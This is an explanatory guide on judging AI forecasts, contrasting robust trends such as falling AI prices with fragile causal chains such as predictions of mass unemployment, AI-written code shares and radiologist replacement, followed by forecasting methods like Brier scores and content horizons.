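# How to tell strongly determined AI predictions from fragile chains of guesses

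## What separates a strongly determined prediction from a chain of guesses

Economists, professional forecasters, AI companies and journalists constantly publish predictions, often with dates, about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost, who will use them and how they will affect jobs and growth. People who plan around AI rely on these predictions, which differ greatly in how much has to go right for them to come true. Some only continue a trend that several separate causes keep moving. Others require a series of uncertain events, each dependent on the one before, and fail if any one of them doesn't happen. Either kind can be stated confidently, so it helps to have a way to work out what a prediction depends on.

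### Falling prices and mass unemployment

One example of a strongly determined prediction is that a given level of AI performance will cost less at the end of 2027 than it did at the end of 2026. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. Nothing new has to happen for the prediction to come true, because prices only have to keep falling, even if they fall far more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the decline to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. If chips stopped improving for a year, better algorithms would still push prices down, and if one company raised its prices, customers could switch to another. Roodman and Bye leave open whether the trend will last, and a prediction that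 prices will fall 13-fold again is much shakier than a prediction that they will fall at all.

The other prediction comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei said "could"; the stronger forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030 requires at least five things to happen.

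AI systems must become able to do a large share of office work. They must also do it reliably and cheaply, which is a separate requirement from doing it in a demonstration. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. Its questions counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the work as inexpensively and reliably as humans do today.

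Then employers have to use the systems. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Anthropic's *labor market impacts* describes an older case in which a possible change mostly didn't happen. A prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs had not moved abroad and still showed healthy employment growth.

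Fourth, employers who do use AI have to dismiss people or stop hiring, instead of giving the same staff better tools. Fifth, the people who lose out have to fail to find other work. Axios' own account describes the early steps in the present tense (the models are improving, the government says little, the public isn't paying attention), then has the decisive step, employers replacing workers en masse, happen "almost overnight". The early steps are well supported, but they give that last step less support than the account suggests.

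In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put most of these conditions into one model of the US economy and ran it to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities, but the assumptions show what mass unemployment would require.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
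|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How far AI use has spread across those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of switching to another type of occupation (0.17 in normal times) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Resulting unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

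Without AI, unemployment in the model is 3.8%. Only the table's extreme column reaches Amodei's range, near the bottom, and it does so by setting every assumption to its extreme value at once. High AI capability alone is not enough to reach that range. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answer was that AI could do 44% of tasks in 2030, not far below the extreme scenario. But they expected employers to use AI for only 40% of what it could do, and expected about half of that use to replace workers. With their answers as inputs, the model gives a median unemployment rate of 4.6%.

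In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust freely, unemployment is 3.1%, lower than it would be without AI. Employers pay office workers less instead of laying them off, and office pay falls to 42% below what it would have been. That would be bad for the workers, but the prediction of higher unemployment would still be wrong. It would also be wrong if people lost their jobs and stopped looking for new ones, because official statistics count only people who are looking for work as unemployed.

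So far, job losses from AI use have not shown up in the overall labor market figures. In July 2026, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact on the US labor market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is weaker evidence against Amodei than it seems, because almost all of the difference between the model's three scenarios appears after 2027.

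### The two kinds of prediction

A *strongly determined prediction* is one that stays likely when you remove any single event, actor or method that supports it. The price prediction qualifies because prices would probably still fall if one company dropped out or chips went a year without progress.

A *chain prediction* comes true only if several uncertain events each happen in turn. Each event is a *link*, a step that has no substitute and could fail even if all the earlier steps happened. In the unemployment prediction, "Employers adopt AI widely" is a link because the technology can't get into offices any other way. "OpenAI releases a better model" usually isn't one, because Google or Anthropic could supply the same capability. A step that follows almost automatically from the one before it, such as a smaller wage bill after mass dismissals, doesn't count as a link either.

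Most claims fall somewhere between the two. One example is the claim that AI will make US output larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. This depends on AI capability and adoption, so it goes beyond extending a trend. But it doesn't require layoffs or a shortage of new jobs, and many industries could each contribute to the gain. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, output rises in all three scenarios, by 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4%. The model more or less guarantees some rise because it assumes that AI makes the work it touches more productive. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well determined, but its size is very uncertain.

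A chain of guesses can also include a firm trend. Falling prices help AI match human workers on cost, one requirement of the unemployment prediction, but they aren't evidence about whether a displaced accountant will find another job.

Chain predictions sometimes come true, and Korinek and colleagues write that none of their three scenarios can be ruled out today. A strongly determined prediction is still not certain. Identifying a prediction as a chain helps readers see which steps to doubt. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists directed their doubt at the step from AI progress to faster growth. They gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, only a little above the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%.

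The survey also asked for *conditional forecasts*, forecasts of one event on the assumption that another has happened. When the economists were asked to assume rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, they raised their growth forecast to 3.5%. They disagreed mainly about a later step in the chain, what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

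### Forecast horizon and causal depth

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. *Causal depth* is the number of links between what is known now and the predicted outcome. The two are different, so a near prediction is not necessarily safer than a distant one.

A prediction about an outcome decades away can depend mainly on one assumption. Karger and colleagues asked experts about the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, now 62%. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts expected it to fall to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of the drop to AI. Much of the rest comes from ageing. People who will be 70 in 2050 are already in their mid-forties, so this part of the forecast mainly assumes that they will retire at roughly the ages people do now. Later retirement or a wave of younger immigrants could make it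 wrong.

An outcome can be near in time and still depend on several uncertain steps. Suppose someone predicts that within four months a particular bank will have replaced its call-center staff with a model that its developer hasn't released yet. The developer has to release the model on time, the model has to pass the bank's tests, and the bank's compliance department has to approve it. The two companies then have to agree on a contract, and the bank has to let the staff go instead of moving them to other work. Each of these five steps may be plausible, but the prediction is still poor despite its short horizon, because all of them have to happen.

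Moving the date later also affects the two kinds of claim differently. "AI prices will still be falling in 2045" is less certain than the same claim about 2027, because the trend has more time to end. "AI will have caused mass unemployment at some point before 2045" is more likely than the same claim about 2030, because slow adopters would have more time to catch up. The prediction still depends on every step in the chain, but each step has more time to happen. The strength of a chain prediction therefore depends heavily on the year it names, and Amodei's "one to five years" covers several claims of quite different strength.

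Links have the practical advantage that people can watch them separately. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities improve, how quickly the technology spreads and how large the productivity gains are. Unrelated economic shocks could blur the early signals, according to the same article.

### How forecasters state and score their claims

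A *probability*, used as a forecast, measures how strongly the forecaster expects something. Someone who gives mass unemployment by 2030 a 20% chance expects that, of many claims they find equally believable, about one in five will come true. If unemployment reaches 12%, that alone doesn't show the 20% was wrong, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, a speaker explained that if you make 100 predictions at 50% confidence, around 50 should come true. The speaker added that it is easy to be calibrated by giving everything a 50% chance, but such predictions are uninformative.

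The *Brier score* catches this, because it rewards confidence as well as honesty. Write the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time earns exactly 0.25, whatever happens, so a forecaster who does worse than 0.25 over many yes-or-no questions would have done better to shrug. A miss at 99% costs 0.98. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these numbers.)

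The *base rate* is how often events of the same kind have happened before. It gives a starting probability, which evidence about the particular case can then change. Korinek and colleagues note that annual US unemployment peaked slightly below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and at about 8% during the Covid-19 recession. Neither of these two latest big shocks pushed unemployment to even the bottom of Amodei's range for a full year, which is a reason to start with a low probability. How low depends on whether past recessions are the right comparison. Earlier waves of new technology are another possible comparison, though Axios argued in its 2025 article that AI could hit faster and affect more industries and jobs than they did.

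Last, a *naive forecast* is a forecast by a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". Experts often do little better. The US government's forecasts of which occupations will grow have mostly got the direction right, but according to Anthropic they have added little beyond what a straight line through past growth would predict. The price prediction is a naive forecast, which is a good part of its strength. The unemployment prediction departs from one, since the simplest guess for unemployment in 2030 is roughly today's rate. Such a departure is sometimes right, because a no-change rule will miss the start of every recession, but anyone who makes one should give a reason for each link in the chain.

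### The procedure

To tell which kind of prediction we have, we first write it down with a date and a measure, and count the links in its chain. We find out how far ahead anyone has managed to forecast that quantity, and how well forecasters have done when one event had to cause another. Then we look for a steady trend, or several separate causes, that could make the claim likely without the chain, and put a probability on whatever chain remains. We compare the claim with the record of past forecasts of AI capability, then with the record on AI adoption and economic effects. A long scenario such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, needs the same treatment one claim at a time. Finally, we decide whether the prediction is firm enough to act on, which depends on both its probability and the consequences of being wrong.

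## Writing the claim down and counting its causal links

We can't count what a prediction depends on until we know exactly what it predicts, and public predictions about AI often leave that open. For anyone to judge a claim later, it needs:

- a quantity, the thing someone will measure
- a threshold, the level it has to reach
- a population, meaning whose code, which workers or which countries count
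- a date
- a source for the answer, preferably one that will publish the figure whichever way it comes out

### Ninety percent of whose code?

Asked about jobs in a public interview on 10 March 2025, Amodei described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was more careful about the longer term, saying that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether the code was secure.

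The claim had a quantity (the share of code that AI writes), a threshold (90%) and a date (10 September 2025 at the latest). It had no population or source, and even the quantity was vague because people disagree about what counts as code.

Several publications later assessed Amodei's prediction, each counting something different. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which estimated the worldwide share of code written by AI from industry surveys and graded the prediction F. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, looked only at Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using Amodei's public remarks and conversations with employees. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* includes a figure for startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now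 writes 100%*, reported on Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool. The most recent figure comes from Anthropic itself and appears in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*.

| Whose code | When | Share written by AI | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code in production, worldwide (The Information) | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% | No |
| All code merged at Anthropic (Redwood Research) | October 2025 | About 50% | No |
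| The same, plus useful throwaway scripts (Redwood Research) | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Code merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams (Redwood Research) | October 2025 | About 90% | Probably |
| A quarter of Y Combinator's Winter 2025 startups (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) | 2025 | 95% or more | Yes |
| Boris Cherny's own code (Nolan) | The two months to late January 2026 | 100% | Too late to count |
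| Production code merged at Anthropic (The Executive Brief) | May 2026 | Over 80% | Too late to count |

"Merged" code is code that a team has accepted into a shared code base, where colleagues may use it or the company may release it. Redwood Research also excluded code that models generate during their own training, since no employee would have written it. Whether the prediction came true depends on which code is counted. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

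When a prediction's wording allows several readings, it is fair to choose the most favorable one that an ordinary listener would accept, and to choose it before looking up the answer. Nobody hearing "the code" would have taken it to mean the code at a quarter of one investor's startups. Taking it to mean Anthropic's merged code is generous but possible, and the prediction failed on that reading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists it as missed.

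But the prediction was less wrong than an F suggests. At Anthropic, the share rose from roughly half after seven months to over 80% after fourteen. The prediction would have worked quite well for planning for 2027, but not for reorganizing a software department around September 2025.

This wording would have avoided most of the argument: "Between 10 August and 10 September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges, according to a figure that Anthropic publishes together with its counting method." It still needs a probability. Redwood Research read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which would give Amodei a Brier score of 0.42 for this one forecast, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

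Writing the claim down also stops it from turning into a different claim. According to Redwood Research, Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, which he had never said it would do. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. Amodei put the gain at roughly tenfold on teams that had reorganized around AI, while Redwood Research guessed that even 90% AI-written code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

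### Working backward from the outcome

Once we have the claim, we trace its causal chain backward from the outcome. We ask what must happen immediately before the outcome, then what must happen before that, and stop when we reach something people have already observed. Working forward from today is more natural but less reliable, because it is easy to move from one plausible event to the next and reach the outcome without noticing a step it needs.

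The causal chain for Anthropic's code is short, with two links. For AI to write 90% of the code the company merges, the models have to write code good enough to merge, and then the engineers have to hand over nearly all their coding. We don't need to trace the chain further back, because models were already writing some code of that quality in March 2025.

A count of causal links can mislead because we can split any event into as many steps as we like. "A hospital starts using an AI system" can become a committee meeting, a budget, a tender, a contract, an installation and a training day. A critic can make any prediction look hopeless this way, while a supporter can pack five doubtful steps into a phrase like "as the technology spreads".

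A step counts as a link only if it could still fail and has no substitute. Installation almost always follows a signed contract, so it doesn't count separately. One supplier's product passing its tests doesn't count either if a hospital could buy from another supplier.

Almost any step could fail in principle, so it helps to look for a realistic example of the step failing, ideally one that has already happened. Two careful people may still count different numbers of steps. This does little harm as long as whoever splits a step gives each part a higher probability than the whole step had, because splitting a step doesn't make the outcome less likely.

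Detail that only makes a story vivid is easier to deal with. We cross it out and see whether the outcome could still happen. A scenario might say which company makes the breakthrough, in which month, and how its rivals' share prices react. If the prediction is only that mass unemployment follows, we can cross out all of these details. But if the prediction includes the company and the month, those must also come true, which makes the prediction less likely even though it is easier to imagine.

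### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, his own field, would outperform them within five years. *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* also quotes a qualification that people often leave out, that it might take ten years. Even that deadline passed in November 2026.

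In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could learn to read scans, but whether hospitals would need new radiologists also depended on medicine, law and economics, which were outside his expertise. Yet nobody on the stage objected, and Gans, an economist, found the argument compelling at the time.

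To judge the advice, we need an outcome that would have justified it, for example that the US would have fewer practicing radiologists in 2021 than in 2016 because AI had taken over their work. AI Forecast Ledger uses much the same test. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. The comparison is memorable, but it leaves out every step between a good image-reading program and an unemployed doctor. Working backward from the outcome and then putting the steps in order, we get six links:

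1. AI reads scans as well as radiologists do, in tests.
2. It also does so in ordinary hospitals.
3. Regulators allow it to work without a radiologist.
4. Somebody accepts liability for its mistakes.
5. Hospitals use it in place of radiologists' reading.
6. The total amount of work left for radiologists falls.

Regulation and liability are separate steps, because a regulator can approve a product that no insurer will cover.

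Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. If Hinton meant only that AI would beat radiologists at some reading tasks, he was right within about a year. But most of the models Mousa surveyed in 2025 detect one condition in one type of image. About 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that US radiologists read.

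Good test results didn't always carry over to hospitals. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data. In the 1990s, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms also did well in trials. From 2001, Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, paid doctors extra for using it. Researchers later looked at 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that the clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

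That software was far cruder than today's AI, so its failure is weak evidence of how well current systems read images. But it does show that this step can fail after the trials have succeeded, so the step counts as a link. The disappointing results hardly slowed adoption, and by 2010 doctors were using such software on about 74% of US mammograms. Adoption didn't depend on clinical proof when the software only assisted a doctor, but such proof matters much more for software meant to work alone.

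US regulators draw the same distinction. Mousa counts over 700 radiology models cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, but nearly all of them require a doctor to read the scan and sign the report. To work alone, a system must also be shown to reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurred one. IDx-DR is one of the few that have passed. It checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and only in adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage.

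Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". But a manufacturer can take the insurer's place. The company that makes IDx-DR promises to pay for damage itself if a clinic has followed the approved instructions. Under the counting rule, the link is therefore that *somebody* takes on the liability. So far, few have done so for software that works alone.

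Many hospitals have adopted AI as an aid to radiologists. Roughly half of US radiologists now use it in some way, according to AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarizes a November market report, which found that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more scans rather than to replace radiologists, and that reimbursement determines which tools spread widely. But AuntMinnie quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could replace a great many radiologists right now. If he's right, law and liability are holding replacement back more than the technology is.

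The last link would have been doubtful even if all the others had held. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. The share is surely higher for radiologists who work from home and read scans all day. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Yet Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. I count the other duties and the extra scans as one link because a big enough fall in one could make up for a rise in the other.

 

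The number of radiologists went up. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the US had 34,328 practicing radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a small increase relative to population, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. It also reports that training places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger cites a different count of radiologists, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Neither count of radiologists starts in 2016, but both run past Hinton's five-year date, and neither shows the decline that his advice assumed.

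The Ledger's headline figure is a poorer source. It forecasts 25.7% growth in the number of radiologists between 2023 and 2055, so it can't show what had happened by 2021. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* derives the figure from training places and the rate at which radiologists leave the profession, so it doesn't predict how many radiologists hospitals will need.

Radiologists' pay suggests strong demand. They earned an average of $609,684 in 2025, up 6.6% in a year, according to a survey covered in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Another survey, in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*, put the figure at $571,000. Economists and radiology researchers still disagree about how much scanning is growing. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez,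 2026) describes a reply to a medical journal article that had claimed a decline. According to the reply, the article relied heavily on data ending in 2016, and radiologists' workload has since reached record levels.

Hinton explained what he got wrong in a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said that cheaper reading had led to more scans, and that he hadn't known enough about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Both mistakes concern the last link. Someone could have caught the second at the time by asking what radiologists do all day. Gans and his co-authors did catch it, and their book *Prediction Machines* lists five roles that would remain for people in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term.

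Hinton also says he was too early. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he puts his error at about a factor of three, which would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031. A later date gives regulators, insurers and hospitals more time, but radiologists would still have other duties, which Hinton now expects them to keep doing. He now predicts that AI will eventually read nearly all scans. That claim no longer depends on the sixth link, so it is less fragile than his 2016 claim, though it still needs a date.

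## Finding how far ahead the quantity can be forecast

Hinton's new claim about scans still needs a date, but a date is useful only if people can forecast that kind of quantity that far ahead. For many quantities, they can't forecast more than a few months ahead. Economists have some of the best records for checking this, because they have forecast the same few quantities for decades and official statistics later showed how far off the forecasts were.

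### When a forecast stops beating the average

Weather forecasters know roughly how far ahead they can forecast. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) note in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* that forecasters usually give the public daily temperature forecasts for no more than seven days ahead. For a date a year from now, a forecaster's best answer is the usual temperature for that time of year.

The *content horizon* is the longest forecast horizon at which forecasts still beat the long-run average of the quantity. To find it, we compare two errors. One is the *mean squared error* of the forecasts, the average of their squared misses. The other is the *variance* of the quantity, which is the mean squared error of someone who forecasts the long-run average every time. For forecasts made *h* periods ahead:

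R²(h) = 1 − (error variance at horizon h) / (variance of the quantity)

The error variance equals the mean squared error as long as the forecasts aren't too high or too low on average. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and a forecast no more accurate than always predicting the average has an R² of 0. Suppose growth typically strays two points from its average, which gives a variance of 4. Forecasts that typically miss by one point have an error variance of 1 and an R² of 0.75. If they typically miss by three points, the error variance is 9 and R² is −1.25, so the average would be a better forecast.

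R² falls more slowly when the quantity takes longer to return to its average. The simplest model of this is a *first-order autoregression*. In each period, a fraction α of the gap between the quantity and its long-run average remains, and a new random shock is added. If the current value is Y and the average is μ, the expected gap is α(Y − μ) after one period and α^h (Y − μ) after *h* periods. The best forecast for *h* periods ahead is therefore μ + α^h (Y − μ), which gets closer to the average as *h* grows.

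Multiplying a quantity by α^h multiplies its variance by α^(2h), so the forecast accounts for that share of the variance. The rest comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, which no forecaster using this model can know. This leaves an error variance of (1 − α^(2h)) times the variance of the quantity, so:

R²(h) = α^(2h)

Quarterly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, is volatile. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) estimated its α at 0.42. After a quarter with growth one point above average, the best forecast is 0.42 points above average for the next quarter and 0.18 points above average for the one after that.

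The gap between US output and its long-run upward trend lasts much longer. A regression on data from 1967 to 2008 in Econbrowser's *Interesting Econometric Result of the Day*, a post on an economics blog, gives an α of 0.945, so about half of any gap is still there three years later. The formula gives these values of R²:

| Quarters ahead | Growth (α = 0.42) | Output relative to trend (α = 0.945) |
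|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 89% |
| 2 | 3% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 8 | About 0 | 40% |
| 20 | About 0 | 10% |

R² never quite reaches zero in this model, so we have to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5%, forecasts of growth are useful for one quarter, and forecasts of output relative to trend are useful for 26 quarters, or six and a half years. Both columns describe the same economy, so an economist can be fairly sure that output will still be below trend next year but have almost no idea how fast it will grow in a particular quarter.

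The persistent column is uncertain because the estimate of 0.945 has a standard error of 0.03, so the true value could be close to 1. At exactly 1, output has no fixed trend to return to, so gaps never close and the formula no longer applies. Econbrowser's own tests were inconclusive about whether US output returns to a fixed trend.

### How far ahead professionals can forecast growth

Professional forecasters use surveys, interest rates, government budgets and the news as well as last quarter's growth. To see how much this extra information helps, Breitung and Knüppel used data from Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly surveys these forecasters. They took the average forecast for each of the G7 countries (the US, Japan, Germany, the UK, Italy, Canada and France) and for the euro area, from 1996 to 2016.

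They applied two tests. One compares the mean squared error with the variance, as above. The other checks whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, so forecasts that are always a point too high can still pass it. For each country, they tested forecasts one quarter further ahead at a time until the forecasts failed.

For quarterly GDP growth, the median content horizon was one and a half quarters on the error test and two quarters on the other test. The US horizon was two quarters on both. Italy's was one quarter on the error test and five on the other, so the choice of test can greatly change the result for a single country. After testing GDP, consumer spending, inflation and interest rates, Breitung and Knüppel concluded that forecasts of key variables contain little information beyond two to four quarters ahead.

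Professional forecasters predicted inflation only about as well as simple arithmetic would have. The median content horizon, meaning how far ahead their forecasts beat the long-run average, was three quarters. But the survey asked how prices would compare with a year earlier, and part of that year has already passed when a forecast is made three quarters ahead. A forecaster who combined the known price rises with the long-run average for the remaining quarters would also have beaten the average up to three quarters ahead.

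Japan was an exception. Its government made large increases in the sales tax and announced them well in advance. When Breitung and Knüppel included those periods, forecasts of Japanese inflation were still useful six quarters ahead, the longest horizon they tested. Forecasters could predict further ahead because the government had already decided on the tax increases that would move prices.

Two quarters may underestimate how far ahead GDP growth can be forecast. Breitung and Knüppel warn that their tests can make the content horizon look too short when forecasts help only a little or when there are few forecasts to test. A better method might also forecast further ahead. But Galbraith and Tkacz tried several statistical methods on US and Canadian data, including some that drew on more than 200 economic series, and none extended the content horizon for GDP growth beyond two quarters.

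People publish longer forecasts anyway. Galbraith and Tkacz looked at about eighty forecasting studies. Among those on US GDP, the median study forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and the longest up to forty. Forecasting that far can be reasonable, because someone drawing up a ten-year budget needs a number for every year. But a growth forecast for the tenth year is usually just the long-run average, even if the forecaster doesn't say so.

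### One quarter or eighteen months?

Other studies give quite different content horizons for GDP growth. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006) found a limit of about 18 months in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, also using Consensus Economics surveys, for 18 developed countries between 1989 and 2004. Breitung and Knüppel report that Galbraith and Tkacz found a limit of about one quarter for growth since the previous quarter and about four quarters for growth since the same quarter a year earlier.

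Much of the gap comes from how each of them defined growth. Isiklar and Lahiri looked at annual growth, which compares average output in one calendar year with average output in the year before. Suppose output is 100 in the first quarter of 2026, then 101, 102 and 103, and stays at 103 throughout 2027. The average for 2026 is 101.5, so annual growth in 2027 is about 1.5%, even though the economy doesn't grow during the year. A forecaster in January 2027 could get this almost right knowing only what happened in 2026.

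Isiklar and Lahiri also count their 18 months back from the end of the year being forecast. For 2027, that means the middle of 2026, only two quarters before the year begins. Measured from the start of the year, their result is close to Breitung and Knüppel's.

Isiklar and Lahiri found that forecasters hardly changed their numbers between 24 and 18 months before the end of the year, and that the forecasts improved most between 13 and 10 months before it. At 12 months, the forecasts for every country except Ireland and Portugal were better than assuming the same growth as the year before. At 24 months, most only matched that rule or did worse. The comparison is a bit unfair at the longer horizons, because the rule uses a growth figure that forecasters didn't have yet. Even at 24 months, most forecasts were better than assuming the average growth of the previous ten years. So forecasts made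 more than 18 months ahead may contain some information, but not much.

Anyone who claims that "AI will raise growth" has to specify which growth rate they mean. "US output will be 3% higher in the fourth quarter of 2027 than a year earlier" is a different forecast from "US output will grow by 3% in 2027", and the two can depend to different degrees on information that is already public when they are made.

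### Quantities that change slowly

Some quantities have much longer content horizons. Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts of the US trade balance, as a share of GDP, were still clearly useful 15 quarters ahead. Forecasts of the US government's budget balance were useful for at least 16 quarters, the longest horizon tested. A country with a large trade deficit this year will probably have one next year too, because its industries and spending habits change slowly.

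Galbraith and Tkacz caution that these long horizons may be overstated. If a quantity's average shifts during the period studied, a forecast based on recent values will easily beat the average of the whole period. The quantity can then seem forecastable far ahead only because the benchmark is out of date. They suspect this happened in their results for inflation in particular.

Population is the classic slow-moving quantity. To forecast how many people of working age a country will have in fifteen years, a forecaster can start by counting the people who already live there. Deaths and migration can still change the number, and migration can change quickly when a war starts or a government closes a border. The number of children starting school in 2041 is much harder to forecast because they haven't been born yet.

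The size of an occupation also changes slowly. A forecast in 2010 that the number of US radiologists would stay the same would have been only about 10% too low twelve years later. If a radiologist's career lasts about 35 years, roughly 3% of them leave each year. Even if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 and no new radiologists had started work, the number would have fallen by only about 14% in five years. Doctors already in training would have made the fall smaller.

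But an accurate forecast of a level can be of little use. The forecast that repeated the 2010 figure came within about 10%, yet a hospital couldn't use it to judge whether radiologists would become easier or harder to hire. The hospital would need to know how the number of radiologists will change relative to the amount of work.

### Recessions and other turning points

A *turning point* is the moment when a quantity stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse. People often want to know about turning points most, and economists have a poor record of forecasting them.

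An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 of them, about 12% of the years they covered. They counted a recession as forecast if the average forecast in the Consensus Economics survey was for output to fall.

| Forecast made in | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
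|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In October, with more than three-quarters of the year over, forecasters still expected growth in 35 of the countries that were in recession. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly as the private forecasters. All five of the early successes came in 2008 or later, perhaps partly because some of those recessions continued from the year before, and it is easier to forecast that a fall will continue than when it will start. In Greece, for example, output fell every year from 2008 to 2013.

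Forecasters predicted a recession in only 13 of the 1,306 forecasts they made in April of the year before, so false alarms were rare. Five of the 13 recessions happened. That is 38%, about three times the base rate of 11.7%, so an early recession forecast deserves attention. An early forecast of growth is almost no evidence about whether a recession is coming. Recessions followed 148 of the 1,293 growth forecasts, or 11.4%, which is close to the base rate. Someone who had always said "no recession" would have been right slightly more often than the forecasters were.

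This comparison is a little harsh. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance of a recession will usually still forecast growth, because growth is more likely. A single-number forecast leaves out the risk of recession, which a published probability would have shown readers.

Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. In December of a boom year, forecasts of that year's growth were still about 1.5 points too low on average.

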